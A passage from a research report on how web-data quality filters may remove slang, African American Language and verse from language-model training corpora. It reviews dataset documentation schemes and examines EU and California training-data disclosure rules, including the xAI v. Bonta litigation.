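*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports another lasting difference. In the last part of pre-training, one copy of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on ordinary web pages and another on material about safety. Both then went through the same kinds of post-training. Scores for safe behaviour later fell by 25.3 points in the copy trained on web pages and by 10.5 in the other. The tests covered only safety, and the result is less certain than similar ones for OLMo because the copies' scores already differed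 before the fall.

### An experiment on filtering, slang, dialect and verse

None of these retraining experiments measured how well a model understands or writes slang, dialect or verse. Olmo 3's published pool would make such an experiment possible, because it contains the pages from before the selection by quality score. Researchers could train one model on the highest-scoring third of the web pages in each topic, and another on a random third of the same pages. Every other part of the training would stay the same:

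| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use the same topics in the same proportions | Extra pages about music could otherwise explain better slang |
| Use the same number of tokens and repeat no pages | Extra training or repetition could improve any skill |
| Keep the tokenizer, model size and training schedule the same | Each can affect how a model handles unusual spelling |
| Train at least three models on each corpus, with different random starting values | Identical data can produce slightly different scores |
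| Remove the test material from both corpora | The random corpus may contain more slang dictionaries and lyrics |
| Give all models the same post-training | Differences in the assistants then come from pre-training |

Minder and colleagues used a different control in their filtering comparison. The filtered model received the harmful documents too, but the training program ignored its errors in predicting them. This kept the text in the same order for both models but gave the filtered model less to learn from. The method suits a blocklist that removes a few per cent of the text, but it would be a poor choice here because the filter rejects two thirds of the pages.

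To test slang, the researchers would need expressions in use before the end of 2024, when Olmo 3's crawl ends. They should include vulgar expressions, since many existing tests leave these out. The models would define each expression with and without an example sentence, and people who use the slang would judge whether the sentences the models write with it sound natural. Expressions coined after the crawl would serve as a check, because neither model could have learned them in pre-training and any difference in scores would have to come from inference.

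For dialect, native speakers of African American Language (AAL) could supply conversation transcripts and rewrite the same content in standard English. Researchers would then compare the probability each model gives to the two versions. Song lyrics would be a poor substitute for everyday speech. For verse, researchers could test the models on poems written after the crawl and have readers judge the models' own poems without knowing which model wrote them. An infini-gram search of each corpus would reveal any lines the models had copied.

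Small models often write so badly that readers can't tell them apart, so the probabilities the models assign to human-written text would be a more sensitive measure than readers' ratings. Ettinger and colleagues solved a similar problem with benchmarks by measuring the probability a small model assigns to a human-written answer. They divide the result by the number of bytes in the answer, which matters for slang because a tokenizer may split "nxt wk" into more pieces than "next week".

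The researchers should test both the base models and the assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training made models behave less like people in psychological experiments, and that some of the largest differences were in experiments on language. If the less filtered base model handled slang better but the two assistants handled it equally well, post-training would be hiding the benefit of lighter filtering. If the base models also handled slang equally well, the quality score would be unlikely to be the cause of weak slang in models of that size.

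If a model trained on the random corpus did better, that would show that the filter had an effect, but not which discarded pages were responsible, because the random corpus would include spam, product lists and forum threads together. To find out, the researchers could build a third corpus by replacing the informal pages in the random corpus with standard English pages of similar length, topic and quality score. If a model trained on this third corpus lost the advantage, informal text would be the likely reason for it.

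The cost would be modest by the standards of AI research. Pre-training Olmo 3 32B took about 980,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $2 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. The computing needed is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens would cost about $17,000. Nine such models would cost about $150,000, not including post-training or payments to readers.

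### From open models to closed ones

A filter experiment on open models would be good evidence about the same filter's effect on a similar closed model, but weaker evidence about the size of that effect, which may change greatly with the size of the model. Mohri and colleagues found that filtering helped their smallest models and hurt larger ones that had trained for long enough. The 18-point gain in Minder and colleagues' experiment shrank to about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth as much text. An experiment with one small model could therefore miss an effect or even get its direction wrong. Training models of several sizes would reveal a trend, though extending it to the largest closed models would still involve some guesswork.

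Researchers can predict a model's overall loss much more reliably than its fluency in informal language. Hall reports that a 129-billion-parameter Marin model came within 1% of the loss the team had predicted before training. But informal text makes up a small part of most corpora, so a model's slang could improve or get worse while its average loss still matched the prediction.

The best open-data models are also less capable than the best closed ones. The developers of one recent Marin model estimate that it is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). This gap alone does not make experiments on open models irrelevant, because older closed models had many of the same difficulties with slang and verse.

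Differences in training data are a more serious obstacle. A result from Olmo 3's corpus may not apply to a closed model, even one of the same size, because the closed model may have learned from very different text. Its developer may also have licensed novels or private chat archives that make up for what its web filters removed.

If the proposed experiment found that filtering by a quality score made models worse at AAL, the same explanation would become more plausible for a closed model with similar difficulties. To attribute those difficulties to filtering, outsiders would still need to know whether the company used such a score, how much AAL it removed, and whether text from other sources replaced it.

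## Proposals for documenting datasets

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard ways to document a dataset. A developer could follow most of them in full without publishing how much African American Language (AAL) a filter removed, so readers couldn't tell whether a dataset contains little AAL because the filter removed it disproportionately or because the source text had little to begin with.

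### Forms for describing a dataset

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a form specifically for language data. Its main fields are:

- the reasons for choosing these texts
- the variety of language, as a standard code and a description in words
- the speakers or writers, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class
- the same details for anyone who labelled the data
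- the situation, such as the time, place and audience, and whether the language was edited or spontaneous
- the genre and topic

A later version, in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021), adds an ordered list of processing steps. It also covers every filter and the reason for choosing it.

These fields are well suited to recording dialect, but developers can rarely fill them in for web text. One of Bender and Friedman's examples covers about 19,000 tweets, and even for those they could confirm only that mainstream Australian and American English were present. For billions of web pages, an honest developer would have to write "unknown" in most of the fields about speakers. Bender and Friedman reasonably consider it better to acknowledge missing information than to omit it, but readers can't use an "unknown" entry to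 explain why a model is weak at AAL.

Data statements may be more useful for the filters. Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American program for tracking disease through tweets. The program works badly because its language identifier was trained on edited American and British English and discards most local tweets as "not English". A data statement for the identifier would have warned the hospital. The reference set behind a quality classifier is also much smaller than a web crawl, so it is easier to describe. Readers could guess from a description of it which dialects the classifier would remove, but they might guess wrong, as they easily could have about the Wikipedia-based classifiers that Deas and colleagues tested.

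In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) wrote questions for documenting any kind of dataset, from its purpose to its maintenance. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), there are more than fifty. Some are relevant to dialect, such as whether the dataset is a representative sample of something larger and how any subpopulations are distributed within it. But Gebru and colleagues mention "removal of instances" only as an example of processing, and they request a description rather than a count, so "We removed low-quality pages with a classifier" would be an acceptable answer. Their questions about the raw data and the processing software are more useful, because if a developer published both, readers could count the removed instances themselves.

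*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), from Google, divides dataset documentation into 31 themes, including filtering criteria and known skews in the data. It recommends covering a theme at three levels of detail. For African American Language (AAL), a developer could report whether the corpus contains any, how much it contains, and why. The developer could also report how much AAL they removed, but none of the themes requires this.

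Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition goes further, requiring developers to supply enough information for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must fully describe all the training data, including data they can't share, and how they selected and filtered it. They must also list where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale, and publish the complete code for processing and filtering. Outsiders could run that code on a public crawl and count what each filter removed, as they can for Olmo 3, but for a private chat archive they would have only the description.

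The definition does not specify what "equivalent" means. Two models could have the same benchmark scores and differ greatly in AAL. In *The data requirement*, a discussion of an earlier draft on the organisation's forum, a participant had already asked what the information should be sufficient for. Some critics want developers to publish all the data instead. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Fiction would suffer in particular, as it probably does in the Common Pile.

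### How developers fill in the forms

Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) contrasts an apparent consensus on dataset documentation since 2018 with what commercial developers do. A completed datasheet may also contain very little information. Meta released its OPT models with a datasheet that describes the corpus as a filtered "union of the following datasets", and did not host the final version of the corpus.

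Pushkarna and colleagues saw similar problems among more than 18 people writing Data Cards. The writers often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, including its errors, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Questions about reasons were the hardest for them because they had never put much of that knowledge into words. Documentation for web corpora may be especially likely to be copied, since so many developers reuse the Gopher rules. The same rules can remove a different share of informal text from each new crawl, so a copied description could describe the method correctly but misstate its effect.

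Islam and Zaman checked whether releases explained the purpose, methods and techniques of their data processing. Of the 27 open-weight releases they audited, 14 met the requirement for purpose, ten for methods and six for techniques. All 14 open-data releases met all three requirements, though a developer can meet them without giving any amounts. Documentation can also disappear between releases, as it did for Llama.

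### Checking for a text without seeing the corpus

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that developers publish a compact file that outsiders can use to check whether a corpus contains a given text. They cut the corpus into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and record each piece in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each piece, several mathematical functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To test a new piece, the program uses the same functions to find its positions and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the piece was never stored. If all are 1, it probably was, although other pieces may have set the same bits by chance.

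The portrait of The Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus, and gives a false match for about one in a thousand pieces that are not in the corpus. Any text of at least 99 characters contains a complete 50-character piece wherever the cuts fell, so the invented forum post from the beginning, at about 140 characters, is long enough to check. Because the positions of the cuts are unknown, the program has to try all 91 possible starting points in the post. If the post were not in the corpus, this would give it about a 9% chance of at least one false match. Requiring two matches exactly 50 characters apart would make a false result extremely unlikely. But if the post were in the corpus, this test would miss it about 18% of the time, because the cuts would leave only one complete piece.

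A data portrait can only check whether a text the user already has is in a corpus, so it can't list or count the corpus's African American Language (AAL). It could still help measure how filtering affects AAL. Because Common Crawl is public, a researcher could collect 1,000 of its pages that native speakers had confirmed as AAL and 1,000 similar pages in standard English, then check how many of each were in the finished corpus. If 50 of the AAL pages and 200 of the others remained, AAL pages would have been kept a quarter as often. The researcher still wouldn't know which filter was responsible or how often the model saw the remaining pages.

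### A sample record

None of these proposals requires counts of discarded text by register. The record below gives such counts for an invented corpus. Amounts are in billions of tokens, with each register's share of the total in brackets. The subtitles do not go through the filters.

| | Forums and comments | Fiction | Verse and lyrics | Film dialogue | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
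| Source | Web crawl | Web crawl | Web crawl | Licensed subtitles | Web crawl | |
| Before filtering | 160 (8.0%) | 40 (2.0%) | 20 (1.0%) | 10 (0.5%) | 1,770 (88.5%) | 2,000 |
| After language check | 144 (8.0%) | 38 (2.1%) | 18 (1.0%) | 10 (0.6%) | 1,590 (88.3%) | 1,800 |
| After length and symbol rules | 90 (9.0%) | 34 (3.4%) | 6 (0.6%) | 10 (1.0%) | 860 (86.0%) | 1,000 |
| After quality classifier | 16 (4.0%) | 16 (4.0%) | 2 (0.5%) | 10 (2.5%) | 356 (89.0%) | 400 |
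| Duplicates removed | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 136 | 150 |
| Sampling weight | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Used in training | 7 (2.8%) | 10 (4.0%) | 3 (1.2%) | 10 (4.0%) | 220 (88.0%) | 250 |

If a model trained on this corpus handled chat badly, a reader would know which processing steps to check. The length and symbol rules removed a lot of forum text but a larger fraction of the other text, so the forums' share rose. The quality classifier then kept only 18% of the forum text, compared with 42% of the rest, and the sampling weight halved the remaining forum text. Restoring the weight to 1 would add 7 billion forum tokens, but loosening the classifier could add far more, because it discarded 74 billion.

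Reporting only the final shares would be misleading about verse, which rises from 1.0% of the crawl to 1.2% of the training text. The model saw only 1 billion of the original 20 billion tokens of verse, each three times.

A developer could estimate the figures as follows:

| Figure | Method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Label each document at collection | Almost none, though a page may contain text copied from elsewhere |
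| Total tokens at each step | Count them in the processing logs | Almost none |
| Share of each register before filtering | Have people label 10,000 random pages | 0.5 percentage points for forums, 0.2 for verse |
| Share of each register that survives the filters | Log which filter removes each of those pages | 2 points for forums, 6 for verse |
| Duplicates by register | Label a random sample of the removed copies | Small for exact copies, but near-copies depend on the developer's definition |
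| Sampling weight | Copy it from the training settings | None, unless the mix changed during training |

The sampling errors are 95% margins of error. The 10,000 pages would include about 800 from forums and 100 of verse, so the estimates for verse are less certain. The developer would also have to weight each sampled page by its length, because the record gives amounts in tokens.

Classifiers could label every page by register automatically. *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes sorting web text this way and training small models on one register at a time. The choice of register substantially affected benchmark results, so register is a sensible unit for documenting a dataset. But *Beyond the English Web* (2021) notes that skewed data and low performance limited most earlier classifiers, and even a good classifier can badly misestimate the share of a rare register. If verse makes up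 0.5% of a corpus, a classifier that finds 80% of it and mislabels 1% of everything else as verse will put its share at 1.4%. A hand-labelled sample can be used to correct this estimate.

### Reasons for the choices

Orr argued in October 2026 that even a detailed list of a corpus's contents gives little accountability, because it doesn't explain why the developer included the material or how people could object. Developers also make many choices by trial and error, then document them as an orderly sequence, which hides that they could have chosen differently. Orr cites a 2024 interview study that found datasets reflect their creators' personal judgments and trade-offs. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) bases its recommendations on interviews with 18 leading dataset creators.

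One of Orr's examples shows a gap in the sample record. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose pages. Orr points to research suggesting that crawlers can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. A small forum that few sites link to might never be collected, so its posts would be missing even from the record's "Before filtering" row.

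Orr is persuasive about accountability, but an explanation of a model's behaviour depends less on the developer's reasons. Removing 90% of forum text has the same effect on a model whether the developer wanted to avoid insults or save money. Reasons can still help a reader judge whether the loss was deliberate. If a developer chose a cut-off because it gave the best results on science questions, probably nobody checked how it affected slang.

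A stated purpose such as "to improve quality" doesn't explain why a developer kept 40% of the text rather than 60%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording such decisions in datasheets so that later users don't have to infer them. A dated log of the cut-offs a team tried, with the test results for each, would be better still, because it would be harder to rewrite afterwards as a neater account of the decision.

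### Cost, mislabelled dialect and privacy

Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets always take time and can expose a company to legal risk. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes writing full datasheets for three popular datasets and shorter "data briefs" for the rest, because full datasheets required too much work. Bender and Friedman imagine that a strict requirement for data statements could lead conferences to reject papers from under-represented regions and other researchers to avoid making new datasets.

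Developers cannot meet some disclosure requests, however much they spend. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that a California bill would require developers to list registered copyrighted works, although no machine-readable catalogue of those works exists. Counts by linguistic register are much easier to produce. If three people each spent a minute per page labelling the 10,000 sample pages, at $30 an hour, the work would cost about $15,000, a tiny fraction of what IBM spent on processing data.

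Dialect is harder to count than register because it is rarer. If 0.1% of pages were in African American Language, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. The developer would have to use a program to find likely pages, and Deas and colleagues found that the one they used was wrong about most of the pages it labelled.

Such errors cancel out of a retention rate only if they are equally common before and after filtering. Suppose a program labels 500,000 pages as AAL before a filter and 100,000 after it, which suggests the filter kept 20%. Native speakers then read 500 pages from each group and confirm 40% of the first but only 20% of the second, perhaps because the filter kept proportionally more articles about rappers. The corrected numbers are 200,000 and 20,000, so the filter kept about 10%, with a margin of error from roughly 8% to 12%. This estimate still leaves out AAL that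 the program never labelled.

Native speakers can make this correction fairly consistently. Deas and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.75 on whether a text had AAL features, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team used a second program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving". It is reliable for trends in large collections rather than for single texts, so it is adequate for a record of totals.

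Counting constructions also reduces one privacy problem, because it describes the language of a page without guessing the writer's race. Bender and colleagues advise against using classifiers to infer who people are. They recommend publishing figures only for a whole dataset and giving ranges when a community is small. A developer could follow this advice by combining small forums into one row.

Data Portraits carry a different risk. Marone and Van Durme note that a Bloom filter protects text poorly when an attacker can list every possibility. Somebody who knew all but four digits of a stored 50-character string could test all 10,000 combinations, though about ten incorrect combinations would also match.

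### Partial access

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish written descriptions of training data from access to the data, which can mean checking whether it contains a particular text, seeing a portion of it or getting all of it. A written description reveals the least but is very hard to verify from a finished model, because outsiders can't confirm that a developer's list is complete unless they know what might be missing.

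Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a minimum standard of publishing which sources went into which dataset. This could reveal whether a model learned from a forum archive, but not how much of the archive survived filtering. The sample record would show how much of each register survived, without identifying any particular forum.

A searchable index would let linguists read slang in context and check who seems to be using it. But the index for ROOTS, an open corpus, takes up 1.8 times as much space as the text. Marone and Van Durme warn that users could reconstruct whole documents by repeatedly extending their searches, so an index is a poor choice for licensed novels. An index of the finished corpus also leaves out everything the filters removed.

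Vetted researchers would also have access to the discarded text. A developer could keep a random sample of unfiltered pages and log which filtering step, if any, removed each one. Linguists and native speakers could examine the sample on the company's computers under a confidentiality agreement, correct the dialect labels and publish only the totals. The developer would need to save the sample before filtering begins, because the discarded pages may not be recoverable later.

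## What disclosure laws require, and whether it is enough

Proposals for documenting datasets are voluntary, but two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The European Union's law has applied to new models since August 2025, and California's took effect in January 2026. A developer could comply with both without revealing how much informal text its filters removed.

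### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. There is no exemption for open-weight models. Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and should help copyright holders and others to enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. It covers data from every stage of training, but the detail required depends on where the data came from:

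| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link, and the general approach to selection if the provider used only part |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
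| Pages the provider crawled | The crawlers, the dates, the types of website and the top 10% of domains |
| Data from the provider's own users | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider used any, and which models produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text, used in training after filtering. If all 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main mix came from public datasets, the threshold would be about 177 billion tokens. The developer would not have to name Wikipedia, whose share of that mix is far below 3%, and few collections of verse or slang could be large enough. A private archive of chat messages could also go unnamed, because for licensed data the developer only has to tick "yes" and "text".

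The list of domains is probably the most useful part for a study of slang, because a researcher could search it for forums, blogs and fan-fiction sites. But providers rank the domains by how much they scraped, not by how much they kept, so a music forum could appear on the list even if a filter removed nearly all its posts. The list also covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relied on it would not have to list the domains in it.

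Knowing that a developer used Common Crawl still helps. A researcher could sample the same snapshots and estimate the odds of informal to other text before filtering. The earlier formula for retention rates also requires the odds in the finished corpus, which the template does not supply. Providers describe the types of content in general terms, such as "fiction" or "social media comments", and choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission states that it does not require the exact mix of sources. The two developers in the earlier worked example could therefore publish identical summaries, although only one had an uneven filter.

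The template has only two compulsory questions about processing. One is about how the provider respected copyright owners who had opted out of data mining. The other is about how it removed illegal content, which the provider answers with a general description of measures such as keyword lists and classifiers. The Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices" from this second question, including those meant to make a model more capable, so it doesn't cover the Gopher rules or any quality classifier. It probably doesn't cover a blocklist like C4's either, since that list was aimed at offensive words more than at illegal material.

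The Commission left these gaps deliberately. It required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law, and it chose to protect the details of how providers curate their data. Yet the same notice lists scientific research and linguistic diversity among the interests that the summaries may serve. A linguist can learn from a summary that a model was trained on forums, but not whether a filter treated the forum users' dialect unfairly.

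The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, request corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether particular works are in the training data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They can leave gaps in it if they explain why the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

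The AI Office can obtain more than the public can. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI of the Act require most providers to keep technical documentation, including how they selected and filtered their data, and to hand it over on request. But outside researchers have no right to see it, and the annex does not mention how much text each filter removed.

### California's twelve categories

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to the public in the state, whether free or paid. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), it also covers companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, which contains the law's main requirements, exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national-security systems available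 only to a federal entity. Developers of other systems subject to the law must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least twelve topics.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all twelve in fewer than 300 words. The table summarizes its answers.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers |
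| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licensing | Some data comes through partnerships |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
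| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's summary doesn't give proportions, name any filters, or mention forums, dialect, fiction or verse. OpenAI says that its data helps its systems to "enhance human creativity", but doesn't say whether any of that data is creative writing. It also describes all its systems together, so readers can't use the summary to explain why one of its models handles slang better than another. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more about GPT-3 than it does here.

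The answer on cleaning is short partly because the law requires little detail. A developer must state whether it cleaned or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose, but not how it did so or how much data it removed. Islam and Zaman's audit set a higher standard for processing.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) described Anthropic's summary as longer and more structured, and expected other developers to model theirs on these first two. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both as broad, with little detail about particular datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that the headings and bulleted lists in Anthropic's document look like Claude's writing, and that the company is not taking the law seriously. This criticism is more about effort than content,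 since a document that Claude wrote could still be accurate.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, placed its disclosure in a document about its safety framework. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that it names only broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company told a court that it had kept this disclosure "high-level" and "limited" so as not to reveal trade secrets.

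Nobody yet knows whether summaries as general as these satisfy the law. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and Popular AI reports that the state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law against a developer whose summary it considered inadequate.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has asked the federal courts to stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing AB 2013 against it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the company's case.

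In its trade-secret argument, xAI claims as secrets the sources and sizes of its datasets, the mixture of data it chose and its cleaning methods. It argues that rivals who learned its sources would collect the same data, and that they could tell from its cleaning methods which data it believes improves a model. A trade secret is property whose value depends on secrecy, so publishing it destroys that value. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but AB 2013 offers no payment.

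California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a good answer for data cleaning in particular, because xAI objects in its motion to disclosure on that topic only if the state wants more than a "yes" or "no". The company's argument would be stronger against a law that required a table of retention rates.

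xAI's other main argument is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects a decision to stay silent about facts as well as opinions, and xAI argues that a law dictating what it must publish should face strict scrutiny. California would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The company also sees favouritism in the exemptions, because a developer of security software can keep its training data secret while a developer of a creative-writing model cannot. It adds that consumers care about how a model performs, and that tests of its answers tell them more than a list of datasets would.

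xAI is probably right about most consumers. Somebody who wants a chatbot that understands slang will learn more from ten minutes of trying it than from a summary like OpenAI's. But tests of answers can't explain why a model is bad at slang, and xAI's motion itself says that differences between companies' models depend largely on their data.

The state argues that the law helps consumers. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech", meaning factual information about a product, which courts protect less strongly. In July the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief supporting the state. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

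Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, and gave the example of someone checking whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI also complained that it could not tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages", but Bernal considered the list of topics precise enough.

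The ruling was only a partial victory for the state. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, and that later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. xAI lost partly because it lacked evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

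xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The company had argued in its written reply that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a reasonable question about a law whose list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and AB 2013 remains in force while it continues.

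Neither outcome would give researchers much more information soon. If California wins by arguing that the law requires little detail, it would be awkward for the state to demand retention rates under the same law later. If xAI wins, the effects could extend beyond training data. The Institute for Law & AI warns that accepting xAI's arguments would call into question other transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

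### A list of copyrighted works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), introduced by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, concerns copyrighted material in training data. The version before the state senate in June 2026 would have required developers to keep a list of every registered work they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) gives three reasons why the information needed for this list often does not exist. There is no machine-readable catalogue, some owners can register a work without depositing a copy that the public can view, and people who post a story or poem on a forum may not indicate who owns it or whether it is registered.

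This objection is strong for web pages but weak for books. A company that buys and scans printed books, as Anthropic did, can record their titles as it goes. Supporters could reasonably reply that the bill should start with books. Opponents also point out that the bill would apply to hobbyists and non-profit projects, which can't afford a compliance team, although amendments have exempted universities and government bodies.

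A reliable list would help most with attributing literary text. If a chatbot produced a line of verse, an outsider could check whether the anthology that contains it was in the training data. At present, that usually takes a lawsuit or a memorisation test. The list would not show how many copies the model was trained on. It would also cover almost no slang or everyday dialect, because people rarely register the copyright in forum posts.

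The legislature finished passing bills on 31 August 2026, and the governor had until 30 September to sign them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The two-year session ended in August, so if AB 412 had not passed by then, its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Required disclosures and the facts needed for attribution

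The table compares the facts needed to explain a model's slang or verse with the minimum that each law requires a developer to publish.

| Fact needed | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the sources | Large public datasets and the top crawled domains, but not licensed collections | Sources or owners, at a high level |
| Total text used in training | One of three very broad ranges | A number, or a general range |
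| Informal and literary text before filtering | Not required | Not required |
| Retention rate for each kind of text | Not required | Not required |
| Share of each kind of text in the final mix | Types of content, without amounts | General characteristics, without amounts |
| Number of times the model saw a text | Not required | Not required |
| Age of the text | Latest date of collection | Period of collection |
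| Synthetic text | Whether there is any, and which models wrote it | Whether the developer used any |
| Post-training data | Included, but usually not separate from pre-training data | Included for fine-tuning, but not separately |
| Dialects | Regional or demographic features, if readily available and relevant | Not required |

Both laws supply some useful facts. The EU summary should reveal whether a developer trained on another company's model, which could explain why two chatbots make the same odd mistakes with slang. It can also show some post-training data separately, because a separate summary for a modified version of a model already on the market needs to cover only the data used for the modification.

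The missing facts reflect the laws' focus on copyright holders and consumers. A copyright holder wants to know whether a developer took text from a particular website, and the list of domains partly answers that. A California Assembly committee analysis describes AB 2013 as a way for Californians to make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. Both groups have little need to know that a classifier kept a smaller share of forum text than of other text, but a researcher trying to explain a chatbot's stiff slang needs that information.

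The EU could close part of this gap without changing the Act, because the Commission can revise its template in light of experience. Providers already describe types of content such as fiction and social media comments, so the Commission could also ask for rounded amounts of each type before and after filtering. Companies would object that this is too technical for a public summary, and Recital 107 would give them some support. In the meantime, any developer could publish its retention rates in the template's optional box for other information about data processing.
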